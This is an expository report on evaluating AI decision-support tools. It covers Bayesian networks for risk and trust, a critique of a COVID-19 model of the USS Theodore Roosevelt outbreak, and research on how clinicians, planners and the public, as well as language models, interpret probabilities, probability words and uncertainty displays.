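| Patient and sensor | Chance of an alert | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
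| Deteriorating, sensor secure | 90% | 450 | 405 |
| Deteriorating, sensor loose | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Stable, sensor secure | 10% | 8,550 | 855 |
| Stable, sensor loose | 80% | 950 | 760 |

Before any alert, the chance that a patient is deteriorating is 5% (the *prior* probability). When the alert sounds, it rises to 450 out of 2,065, or 21.8% (the *posterior* probability). The chance of a loose sensor rises too, from 10% to 39%. If the nurse then finds that the sensor is loose, the chance of deterioration drops to 45 out of 805, or 5.6%. If the sensor is secure, it rises to 32.1%. Once the alert has sounded, learning about either the sensor or the patient's condition changes what the nurse should believe about the other, even though no arrow joins them.

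The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities the model needs. A complete table for 20 yes/no variables would need more than a million, while a network in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Lai and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates three kinds of question. The ward alert can illustrate each.

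When we *observe* that the alert is silent, the chance that the patient is deteriorating is 0.6% (50 of the 7,935 patients without an alert).

A technician who switches the alert off is *intervening*. The alert is also silent in this case, but the chance is still 5% because the silence no longer depends on the patient. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the analyst deletes the arrows into the variable that the intervention sets.

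When the alert has sounded for a stable patient with a loose sensor, we can ask whether it would have sounded if the sensor had been secure. The tables show that 10% of stable patients set off the alert with a secure sensor and 80% with a loose one, but not how much these two groups overlap. The probability that the alert would still have sounded could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 12.5%.

A prediction from past records estimates what happens to patients under the care they received in the past, but a decision about treatment depends on what would happen with and without it. Suppose patients with a certain condition have a low predicted risk because hospitals have always treated them promptly. A doctor who thinks the prediction describes untreated patients may withhold the treatment. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user who learns from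 such predictions. It shows that one mistaken prior belief can be enough to make outcomes worse than with no decision support, even if the prediction model is sound.

### What the Calgary proposal adds

Lai and colleagues ask first about risk, trust and bias separately, then about each one given another, and finally about one given both of the others. For example, an evaluator can ask for the risk given a level of trust, the trust given a known bias, or the risk of trusting the system when a bias is present. Each question can be about what is observed, what would happen after an intervention, or what would have happened under different conditions.

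"Risk given trust" is an example of why the versions differ. Suppose hospitals where nurses trust the alert more also miss fewer deteriorating patients. This may be because those hospitals have a better alert, which both increases trust and prevents misses. In that case, persuading nurses elsewhere to trust a poor alert would do harm.

The scheme has some problems. Lai and colleagues define the *bias of trust* as baseline trust minus trust after learning something about the system. For the border officer, this is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. But her new trust is more accurate than her baseline trust, so this "bias" measures a correction, not a systematic error. The scheme also has arrows from trust to risk and from risk to trust. A Bayesian network can't contain both unless the analyst separates them in time, so that today's trust affects today's harm and today's harm affects tomorrow's trust.

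A causal network is easier to build when its nodes are things an evaluator can record: the traveller's group, whether the match is right, the officer's stated trust, whether she checks, and the result. The evaluator can then calculate risk from the probabilities and losses. Lai and colleagues did not fill in such a network.

### Grading the source and the information separately

NATO rates intelligence reports with the Admiralty Code, which uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content.

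| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

A report from a poor source is graded E1 if other sources confirm it, and an implausible report from an excellent source is graded A5. A single trust score might put both in the middle. The worst grade is E5. F6 means that neither the source's reliability nor the report's credibility can be judged, so it is the right grade for an untested system's output when there is nothing to compare it with.

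Lai and colleagues apply the code to identity checks. In their example, a document comes from a source with low reliability, but the check gives it high credibility. They conclude that the document is very likely valid, but this depends on the probabilities in the tables. Suppose 90% of valid documents and 10% of forged ones get a high credibility rating. A document with a high rating then has a 93% chance of being valid if 60% of documents from that source are valid, but only a 50% chance if 10% are.

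The grades are ranks, so someone has to assign each one a probability before a network can use it. The code also doesn't record the direction of errors. A thermometer that always reads one degree low and one that errs at random might both get a D, although a nurse could correct the first by adding a degree. Yanushkevich and Shmerko mention a related approach that passes trustworthiness from a source to its evidence and then to a claim.

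### Ranges and belief functions

A network can also use the probability intervals that Lai and colleagues recommend where data are scarce. In the ward example, suppose the share of loose sensors could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The chance of deterioration after an alert then ranges from 26% down to 13%. Both figures are well above the 4.8% action threshold from the earlier ward example, so the nurse should respond either way, and the hospital doesn't need to count its loose sensors first. A *credal network* extends this idea to a set of Bayesian networks with the same arrows but different probability tables.

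If there are almost no data, Lai and colleagues suggest *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which lets experts leave part of their judgment uncommitted. An expert examining a document might give a weight of 0.5 to "forged", 0.2 to "genuine" and 0.3 to "can't tell". The *belief* that the document is forged is then 0.5, and the *plausibility*, which includes the uncommitted weight, is 0.8.

This shows uncertainty more openly than a single invented probability, but the weights are still opinions, and the standard rule for combining them can give badly wrong results. Suppose a passport chip fails to respond. One expert assigns 99% to forgery and 1% to a faulty chip. Another assigns 99% to a faulty reader and 1% to a faulty chip. Under the rule, the chip is certainly faulty, even though both experts thought this very unlikely.

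### The outbreak on the USS Theodore Roosevelt

Lai and Yanushkevich built a Bayesian network for the COVID-19 outbreak on this US aircraft carrier in early 2020. Their data came from *SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Serologic Responses* (Payne, Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues, 2020), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Navy on 382 volunteers from the ship. Of these, 238 (62%) had a current or past infection.

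Among the 283 volunteers who wore face coverings, 158 had been infected (55.83%). Among the 99 who did not, 80 had (80.81%). Lai and Yanushkevich convert such pairs of rates into a *prevention index*:

Prevention index = 1 + (rate without the measure − rate with it) ÷ rate without it

For face coverings, this is 1 + (80.81 − 55.83) ÷ 80.81 = 1.31. For people who take several measures, the model multiplies the indices. The six measures that appear to help give 2.35 together. The chance of infection is then:

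Chance of infection = infection rate ÷ prevention index × (1 + vulnerability)

Vulnerability is 1 if a person is vulnerable and 0 otherwise, and another formula estimates it from age and sex. With an infection rate of 70%, the network predicts that 71.71% of the crew will catch the virus if nobody takes precautions and 48.92% if everyone takes all six.

### Testing the ship model

The index does not reproduce the data it is based on. Dividing 80.81% by the index of 1.31 gives an infection rate of 61.7% for people with face coverings, but the rate in the data is 55.83%. A measure that prevented every infection would have an index of 2, so in the model it would prevent only half of them.

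The main formula can also give impossible results. For a vulnerable person who takes no precautions, it gives 0.70 ÷ 1 × 2, or 140%. The published figure is 79.41%, so the program must have made a further adjustment that the paper does not describe.

The model combines the infection rate among volunteers aged 18 to 24 (68.1%) with the rate among men (65.7%) to estimate that a young man has an 80% chance of being vulnerable. This counts the high overall infection rate twice, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 71%. The difference between the sexes may also not be real. Kasper, Geibe and colleagues (2020) studied the whole crew in *An outbreak of covid-19 on an aircraft carrier* and found nearly identical rates for men and women.

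Workspace cleaning has an index of 0.89, so it counts as harmful in the model. Of the volunteers who did more cleaning, 63.5% had been infected, compared with 57.3% of the rest. The simplest explanation is chance. Payne and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.30 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.16, which includes no effect and a moderate benefit. The intervals for handwashing, hand sanitizer and cleaning of sleeping areas also include no effect, so four of the seven indices may be mostly noise.

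Confounding is another possible explanation. Kasper and colleagues found that about 42% of the weapons department had confirmed or suspected COVID-19, compared with 5% of the deck crew, and noted that people in tighter spaces appeared more likely to catch it. Suppose 40 of 100 sailors in cramped spaces catch the virus, compared with 10 of 100 in the open air. Cleaning has no effect, but 80 of the first group and 20 of the second clean. Then 34% of the cleaners and 16% of the others catch the virus, so cleaning seems to double the risk. Ordering everyone to clean would leave the overall rate at 25%. An analyst could detect the confounding by comparing cleaners with non-cleaners in the same kind of workspace, but the published survey does not break down cleaning by workspace.

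Multiplying the indices assumes that each measure works independently and that its index reflects only its own effect. Lai and Yanushkevich acknowledge that cautious people tend to take several measures at once. As an extreme case, suppose only face coverings work and everyone who wears one also keeps their distance. Both measures would have an index of 1.31, and the model would give the pair an index of 1.71.

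The 70% infection rate comes from dividing about 1,000 infections by 1,417 people. Payne and colleagues report both numbers, but the first is the number of infections found during the outbreak, and the second is the number of people staying on the ship or at the Guam base at the time of the survey. Kasper and colleagues report that 1,271 of the 4,779 crew members (26.6%) tested positive. Swab tests miss some past infections, so the true share was probably higher. Still, the model's prediction for a crew that takes every useful precaution (48.92%) is almost twice the recorded rate.

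The volunteers were not typical of the crew. The Navy isolated infected crew members at the base and eventually moved 4,079 others into hotels, so infected people were probably overrepresented in the survey. The volunteers also reported their own behaviour, and some may have started wearing face coverings only after they were infected.

Lai and Yanushkevich score the risk of missing infections as 4 × the share missed + 3 × the share caught, where 4 stands for "very high" harm and 3 for "high". The score is 3.10 with 9.79% missed, and would be 3.20, about 3% higher, if the test missed 20%. If a missed infection does 20 times as much harm as a quarantine, the same increase in misses would raise the expected harm by 68%.

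A separate problem with the false positive rate is that at least 7 of the 16 people counted as false positives had been infected. The 16 were counted this way because they had antibodies but had not reported an earlier positive test. Payne and colleagues swabbed 12 of them, and 7 tested positive.

### The case for and against such models

The ship model's errors are easy to find because Lai and Yanushkevich published its arrows, tables and formulas. A neural network trained on data from the same volunteers could have learned the same false difference between men and women, and nobody could have found it by hand calculation. A Bayesian network can also combine different kinds of information, such as a behaviour survey, symptoms and the error rates of a test. It can work with missing information too, so if nobody knows whether a sailor is vulnerable, the network averages over both possibilities.

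The main objection is that many of the network's numbers come from a formula or a guess instead of data. Seven yes/no precautions, two sexes and four age groups make 1,024 combinations, but there were only 382 volunteers, so many combinations had no volunteers. A result such as "71.71%" doesn't show which of the numbers behind it came from data. When Lai and Yanushkevich used the network to estimate the infection rate from symptoms and precautions, they started by treating all rates as equally likely, with an average of 50%. Their estimates ranged from 48% to 61%, so they partly reflect that assumption.

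The arrows in a causal model can be as doubtful as the numbers. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people judged which variables cause which in a standard eight-node medical network, and their answers differed widely. Learning the arrows from data is no more reliable. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) learned a network from data on sleep and health that had arrows from occupation to age and gender, although occupation cannot cause either.

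Shaposhnyk and colleagues then had one language model propose arrows and a second one review them, which confirmed 10 of 12. The models suggested that stress and sleep affect each other, but the researchers had to pick one direction because the network can't contain loops. They take the final network's lower entropy (less spread-out probabilities) to mean greater confidence and precision. But a network that gives high probabilities to wrong outcomes also has low entropy, so an evaluator should check calibration instead.

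An evaluator who builds such a network should therefore mark which entries come from data and which from judgment. They should then analyze how sensitive the predictions are to the judgments, and test the predictions on cases that were not used to build the network.

### Do causal models help users?

A hospital can use a causal network for its own analysis without showing the diagram to staff. Experiments on showing people such diagrams have had discouraging results so far.

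*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) reports an experiment in which 337 US adults answered four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. For each question, they were randomly shown a causal diagram, the same information as text, or nothing extra. The researchers had designed the information to point to the right answer.

| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
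| None | 61.6% |
| Causal text | 53.5% |
| Causal diagram | 50.1% |

Participants seem to have had trouble combining the information with what they already believed. With diagrams, those who relied only on the information did better than others. With text, those whose beliefs partly matched the information did worse. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this kind of problem. Its experiments suggest that causal information can help with unfamiliar topics but lead to worse choices on familiar ones. This is a concern for anyone who designs diagrams for experts, although these participants were members of the public.

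Causal diagrams do not always help people with an unfamiliar topic. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) asked 47 people with no experience of hoof trimming to choose treatments for horses' hooves. Detailed diagrams of the causes made them slightly less sceptical of treatments that started early in the causal chain, but they still preferred to fix the symptoms. Müller also cites a study of diagnosis in which causal diagrams did help both clinicians and novices look for more informative symptoms.

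Tests of Bayesian networks with clinicians are at an earlier stage. In *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network*, four clinicians tried a tool for building clinical networks, but the study did not examine how clinicians use such networks to make decisions about patients. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in favour of Bayesian networks, still calls for prospective clinical studies of how the networks affect practice, which display convinces clinicians, and what probability should trigger treatment.

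## How people with and without technical training read probabilities

The calculations so far assume that a user who sees "9%" takes it to mean 9 cases in 100. Many users read it differently, and people who work with statistics every day make some of the same mistakes. An evaluator who doesn't check how users read the numbers may blame misplaced trust for a decision that came from a misunderstanding.

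### Three kinds of background

Dividing users into "technical" and "non-technical" mixes up three kinds of background. *Statistical training* means knowing what a probability, an interval or an error rate is. *Field expertise* means knowing the cases, such as how patients look in the hours before deteriorating. *Familiarity with the system* comes from using the software and seeing how its predictions turn out.

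A nurse with twenty years on the ward knows patient care but may have no statistical training, and she is unfamiliar with an alert the hospital installed yesterday. The data scientist who built the alert knows statistics and the software but could not assess a patient at the bedside.

*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) gives the examples of converting a percentage into a decimal and knowing that 0.01 is larger than 0.001. People with the same schooling or job can differ widely in numeracy.

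### What a 30% chance refers to

The best-known misreading of a probability concerns rain forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast means. Respondents picked the best and the worst of three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

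About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", compared with only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. People in all four European cities chose "time" most often, and most often called "days" the worst answer.

The respondents disagreed about what the 30% was a percentage of, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call the *reference class*, but they made no arithmetic errors. The same confusion about reference classes occurs in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

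Familiarity with rain probabilities helped only a little. New York's media have given them since 1965 and Amsterdam's since 1975, while the mass media in Athens did not give them. Across the five cities, the correct answer, "days", was no more common where such forecasts had a longer history. People who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.2). Forecasters rarely explain what the number means, so people can see it for decades without learning how to read it.

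The survey may overstate the confusion. "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase, and when respondents could use their own words, many restated the forecast as a 3 in 10 chance. The misreading also seems to have had little effect on people's decisions. On average, those who chose "days" would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose "region" at 51%.

Still, the result has held up. *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (Research in Germany, 2020) describes a survey in which only a fifth of respondents correctly understood a 30% chance of rain in Berlin. Many of the others again thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) describes three experiments on the chance of rain that the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues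 at the university ran with more than 450 students.

A ward alert that reads "9% chance of deterioration" doesn't specify whether the 9% refers to patients, readings or hospital stays. Tests of Epic's sepsis model show how much that choice matters. "Of 100 readings like this one, about 9 come before a deterioration" takes longer to read but makes clear that the figure refers to readings.

### What "likely" means to people and to chatbots

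Many organizations write "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving numbers, partly because they think readers can't handle percentages. But readers disagree more about the words than about the numbers. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people placed "likely" anywhere from 50% to 99%. "Possible" had two meanings, one near 5% and the other near 55%.

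Even experts can use probability words loosely. In their review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel report that for some individual physicians "possible" covers a span of 63 percentage points. Patients also take the same words to mean a greater risk than clinicians do, so a doctor who calls a side effect "unlikely" may worry a patient more than she intends.

Describing a probability in words also hints at what to do. "A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening, although both can describe the same probability. Two nurses may therefore respond differently to the same patient if one hears "a small chance" and the other hears "unlikely".

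One remedy is to define probability words in advance. NATO's intelligence standard, for example, defines "likely" as 60% to 90% and "unlikely" as 10% to 40%. Mandel and Irwin showed this scale to 1,202 North Americans, gave them an intelligence forecast in words, numbers or both, and asked them to estimate what probability the analyst had in mind. The estimates agreed better with the standard when the forecast included numbers than when it used words alone. Adding words to the numbers did not improve agreement further.

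This comparison favours numbers to some extent, because a participant who saw "60% - 90%" on the screen could copy it, while one who saw only "likely" had to remember the scale. But staff who read a report weeks after their training also have to remember it. Adding numbers in brackets after the words helps but does not fully solve the problem. Dhami and Mandel report that it raised agreement with the scale used by the IPCC, the climate panel, from 28% to 54%.

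Chatbots and their readers may mean different things by the same probability words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two OpenAI models with a survey of 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. The median for "likely" differed by 15 percentage points between people and GPT-4, and the median for "unlikely" by 10. There was no difference for "almost certain" or "about even". The study has since appeared in a journal, and *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while its reader takes it to mean 65%.

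Newer models are closer to people but still tend to assign higher probabilities to the same phrases. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 phrases to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. For "possible", the models' average was about 51% and the human average about 37%. The exceptions to this tendency were "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

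If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", readers will tend to imagine a lower risk than the probability the model uses the word for. They could be falsely reassured in this way even if the model's probability were perfectly calibrated.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was self-consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and later asked the model what number that word stands for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point error from answering "50" every time. A hospital that uses a small model to turn risk scores into sentences should include the score in the sentence.

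In these tests, the models defined words without context, but context also matters in real use. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they rated as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people.

### A range read as a high and a low

Ranges create a different problem, because readers may not realize that a range expresses uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli showed people a forecast of the daytime high and nighttime low temperatures. A bracket around each number marked its 80% *prediction interval*, the range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. A key next to the forecast explained every number.

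When Joslyn and Savelli asked participants for the most likely daytime high, 36% gave the top of the bracket showing the forecast's uncertainty instead of the number in the middle, and for the night-time low they gave the bottom. These participants had mistaken the bracket for the temperature's rise and fall over the day. Joslyn and Savelli call this a *deterministic construal error*, in which the reader mistakes a statement about uncertainty for a definite prediction of something else.

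The two researchers then tried to prevent the error by changing the design. They used broken lines, blurred the ends of the bar, turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast, and drew a separate line for the daily rise and fall. They also replaced the range with a single temperature and a plus/minus figure, so that participants had to do arithmetic to get the wrong answer. The error persisted in all these versions and nearly disappeared only when they removed the picture and stated the range in text, which 94% of participants read correctly.

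Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people settle on the simplest reading before they look at the key, since one definite outcome is easier to think about than many possible ones. Habit may also contribute, because weather websites usually show a high and a low. They discovered the error by accident and point out that most studies would miss it, because those studies tell participants at the start that the picture shows uncertainty.

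Readers who recognize a range may still misjudge how likely the values in it are. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes an early study by Johnson and Slovic on a chemical in drinking water. Respondents read that the most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million and that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct. In other work, most people assumed either that all values in a range were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, but some thought those at the ends were most likely.

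These habits would lead to different actions when a ward alert gives a risk of "2% to 9%". A nurse who takes the top figure as the risk will call the team, because 9% is above the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example. A nurse who reads the range as a predicted rise from 2% to 9% overnight may wait until morning.

### The nurse scheduling study

Most of these experiments used members of the public. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested 16 people at one hospital who would use such a system. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who draw up shift plans, and they rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were registered nurses.

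The software forecast how many nurses a ward would need on each shift over the next 30 days, and how many would be absent. Every participant used three versions:

- a line showing the forecast
- the same line inside a shaded band, which marked a 95% prediction interval, with a button that opened a short explanation
- the line and band, plus a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened

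According to the explanation, a wider band meant a less certain forecast. For each version, participants answered questions about the late shifts between 10 and 20 March by naming the days that fitted. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 for naming all the right days and no others.

| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
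| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants could read the forecast but not its uncertainty, and the explanations they gave as they worked showed why. When asked for the most uncertain day, many looked for the highest point of the band instead of its widest part. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there".

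Suppose the forecast for Monday is 9 nurses, with a band from 8 to 10, and the forecast for Tuesday is 5, with a band from 2 to 8. Tuesday is far less certain, but Monday's band reaches higher. A planner who looks at the top of each band would put a spare nurse on Monday, when the band extends only one nurse above the forecast, and not on Tuesday, when it extends three above.

Participants kept making the error after reading the explanation. When they were also shown past forecasts, they improved significantly on one uncertainty question, finding 75% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, up from 44%. Their scores on the other uncertainty question went down. Everyone saw the version with past forecasts last, so the improvement may simply have come from practice.

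The band also made participants less confident in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. With past forecasts added, it was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either. The drop probably came from confusion rather than a useful recognition that some forecasts were unreliable, since most participants could not tell which ones were, and confidence was unrelated to how well they answered. Of 44 comments on the band and its explanation, 23 were negative and 5 positive.

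Even participants who understood the band asked what they were supposed to do with it. One planner's answer was to schedule extra staff when the absence forecast was uncertain, but the same planner said that knowing about this uncertainty was not much use to someone who draws up shift plans.

The study illustrates why the three kinds of background need separate names. Most participants had years of scheduling experience but had not learned from it how to read a prediction interval. Their trust in the software was unrelated to their scheduling experience, but it was slightly higher among those with more experience of digital tools (a correlation of 0.28). Some said they felt surer by the third version, but a single session can't show whether weeks of use would correct the misreading.

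In a second task, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan. They accepted 4.4 on average without explanations and 4.5 with them. They liked the explanations, but spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the plan.

The exact scores are uncertain because the study included 16 people from one hospital. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions and tested only one way of showing uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues note that people in some earlier studies understood prediction intervals without any explanation, so the result may depend on the profession or on this chart. The finding that a band's height distracts from its width is more secure because it is based on participants' comments as well as their scores.

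### The same problem in percentages and in counts

Some misreadings happen when readers have to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of people have an illness, and a test detects 90% of those who are ill but wrongly flags 9% of those who are not. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but working that out requires all three figures.

Many people answer 90%, or something close to it. The correct calculation is:

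Chance of illness after a positive test = (1% × 90%) ÷ (1% × 90% + 99% × 9%) = 0.9% ÷ 9.81% = about 9%

The same problem is much easier to solve when it is stated in counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the test finds 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 89 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, which is again about 9%.

Counts of this kind are *natural frequencies*. They come from following one group of people, both ill and healthy, through the test, so they already reflect how common the illness is (its *base rate*). In the percentage version, "90%" refers to ill people and "9%" to healthy people, and the reader has to remember that the healthy group is 99 times larger. Swapping percentages for counts isn't enough on its own, because "90 of every 100 ill people and 9 of every 100 healthy people" still requires the reader to bring in the base rate.

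Physicians find the percentage version hard too. In a 1998 study, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems of this kind. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. The change of wording led to a large improvement, although more than half of the answers were still wrong with natural frequencies.

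A system that gives a well-calibrated probability for each patient has already done this calculation. Users have to do it themselves when all they have is an alarm and a leaflet with its error rates. For Epic's first sepsis model, such a leaflet could have reported that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in the Michigan test and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. Most of the alerts were false, but this is obvious only when the same results are given as natural frequencies. Of 1,000 hospital stays, 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 181 stays, and 22 of those involved sepsis.

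### Errors among people with training

The evidence that statistical training protects against these mistakes is weak. A scientist at the Dutch weather service told Gigerenzer and colleagues that his institute had asked people what a chance of rain meant and found striking confusion, including among meteorologists. The institute's website explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the share of regions that would get rain.

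Professional forecasters also make the deterministic construal error. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which forecasters looked at a map whose colours showed the probability of at least a hundredth of an inch of rain. A third of them took deeper colour to mean more rain. In another study, specialists from emergency management, farming, water and energy looked at maps of the climate outlook. Almost half thought a grey area meant normal temperatures, but it showed the probability of near-normal temperatures. Weather maps normally use colour for amounts, so experience with other maps may have made the error more likely.

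Software developers have trouble producing ranges as well as reading them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites a study in which three groups of developers estimated how long their tasks would take, giving ranges they were supposed to be 90%, 75% or 50% sure of. The ranges were equally wide in all three groups. If the possible times follow a bell curve, a 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range. An evaluator who asks technical staff for a "90% range" should therefore not assume it will contain the true value nine times out of ten.

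Researchers misread confidence intervals, the intervals they use most. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, though many people read it that way. In 2014 Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave six false statements about a confidence interval to 120 psychology researchers and 442 psychology students. On average, both groups accepted more than three. The researchers did hardly better than students who had not yet studied the subject, and those who reported more experience with statistics did no better than their colleagues.

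In many simple cases, the false reading does little practical harm, but other errors with intervals matter more. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) report in *Uncertainty Visualization* that when a line on a map surrounds the likely path of a disaster, people treat the area inside it as dangerous and places just outside as safe. They add that experts as well as novices find intervals hard, and that errors persist even after extensive instruction.

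Data scientists can misread the tools they use to inspect their own models. In a 2020 study of software that shows which inputs drive a model's predictions, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Although the participants knew statistics and machine learning and could run the software, many trusted it too much, and few could accurately describe what its charts showed.

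Few of these studies compare trained and untrained people on the same task, so they don't show that training is useless. But they are a reason to test the people who will explain a system to everyone else, because developers and analysts who misread a chart will pass on the error.

### How much numeracy matters

Studies disagree about how much numeracy explains these differences. *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (Peters) concludes that highly numerate people pay more attention to numbers, understand them better and use them more in decisions. Less numerate people rely more on their emotions, their mood and their trust in the source.

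*The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers*, by Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, reports two studies in which members of the public read forecasts that combined a stated probability, such as a 10% chance of an attack within three months, with a written account of the evidence. Less numerate readers reported a higher risk from the same forecast. Dieckmann found a likely reason in his dissertation. More numerate readers tended to base their judgments on the stated probability and less numerate readers on the story, and a vivid account of how an attack might happen can make a 10% chance feel much larger.

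Other results suggest that numeracy matters less. *Verbal probabilities* reports a correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and how well people's readings of phrases such as "likely" matched official US intelligence guidelines. Differences in numeracy would account for only about 6% of the variation. The study detected no effect of education.

In experiments from Joslyn and Savelli's laboratory, forecasts that included numerical uncertainty led to better decisions and more trust than a single figure with no uncertainty, and people who had not gone beyond high school benefited as much as college graduates. Joslyn and Savelli also cite an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no schooling in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or dry year. The farmers' choices improved with practice. Dhami and Mandel likewise reject the belief that less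 numerate people need words instead of numbers.

The findings conflict partly because they compare different things. Education is a poor substitute for a numeracy test, and two groups can gain equally from seeing a probability even if one understands it less well. For example, if showing a probability raises the share of correct decisions from 50% to 60% in one group and from 70% to 80% in another, both gain 10 percentage points and the 20-point gap between them remains.

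The tasks differed too. Joslyn's participants and the Zimbabwean farmers were given a probability and had to make a practical choice, while Dieckmann's readers also had a story that could influence them instead of the number. That difference may matter for newer hospital systems, which can put a paragraph of reasons beside each risk score. Less numerate staff may rely on the paragraph, in which case even a well-calibrated score would have little influence on what they do. Rollwagen and colleagues did not report their participants' numeracy, so it is unclear whether the nurses who misread the bands had trouble with numbers in general or only with that kind of chart.

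## Choosing and testing a way to show uncertainty

Nurses who misread a shaded band might do better with another display. However, Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) write in *CURE2026*, the outline of a research workshop, that there is still no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty. An evaluator therefore has to choose a display that fits the decision and test it on the people who will use it.

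### The main options

| Display | What the user learns | What stays hidden | Whom it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("90% confident") | How likely the answer is to be right | What the 90% refers to, and how much data is behind it | Users who apply an action threshold |
| Frequency ("right in 180 of 200 similar cases") | The same, plus the reference class and the amount of data | How the developers defined "similar" | Groups with mixed training |
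| Words ("likely") | A rough level | The number, which readers fill in differently | People passing on information by speech, with the number added |
| Colour code | Which side of a cut-off a case is on | Differences within a colour | Staff who sort many cases quickly and have an agreed action for each colour |
| Interval | A range of plausible values | Which values in the range are more likely | Planners who forecast quantities and have shown they can read a range |
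| Sample outcomes (several possible forecasts drawn together) | The spread and shape of what could happen | The most likely outcome, which the reader has to infer | Planners with time to study a chart |
| Set of possible answers | Which answers are still plausible | Which answer in the set is most likely | Experts choosing among many diagnoses or identities |

The last column gives starting points for a test, since few studies have compared these displays on the same professionals.

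### Frequencies, colours and intervals

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, compared showing uncertainty as a percentage with showing it as a frequency. Participants read about residents of a retirement village and an AI that predicted who was at risk of heart disease. One group saw only the AI's confidence, such as 90%. A second group also saw how often the AI had been right about similar residents, such as 180 times out of 200, and a third group saw both versions in turn. The 86 people who gave valid responses rated explanations with uncertainty information better in several respects than explanations without it, and the frequency version better than the percentage alone.

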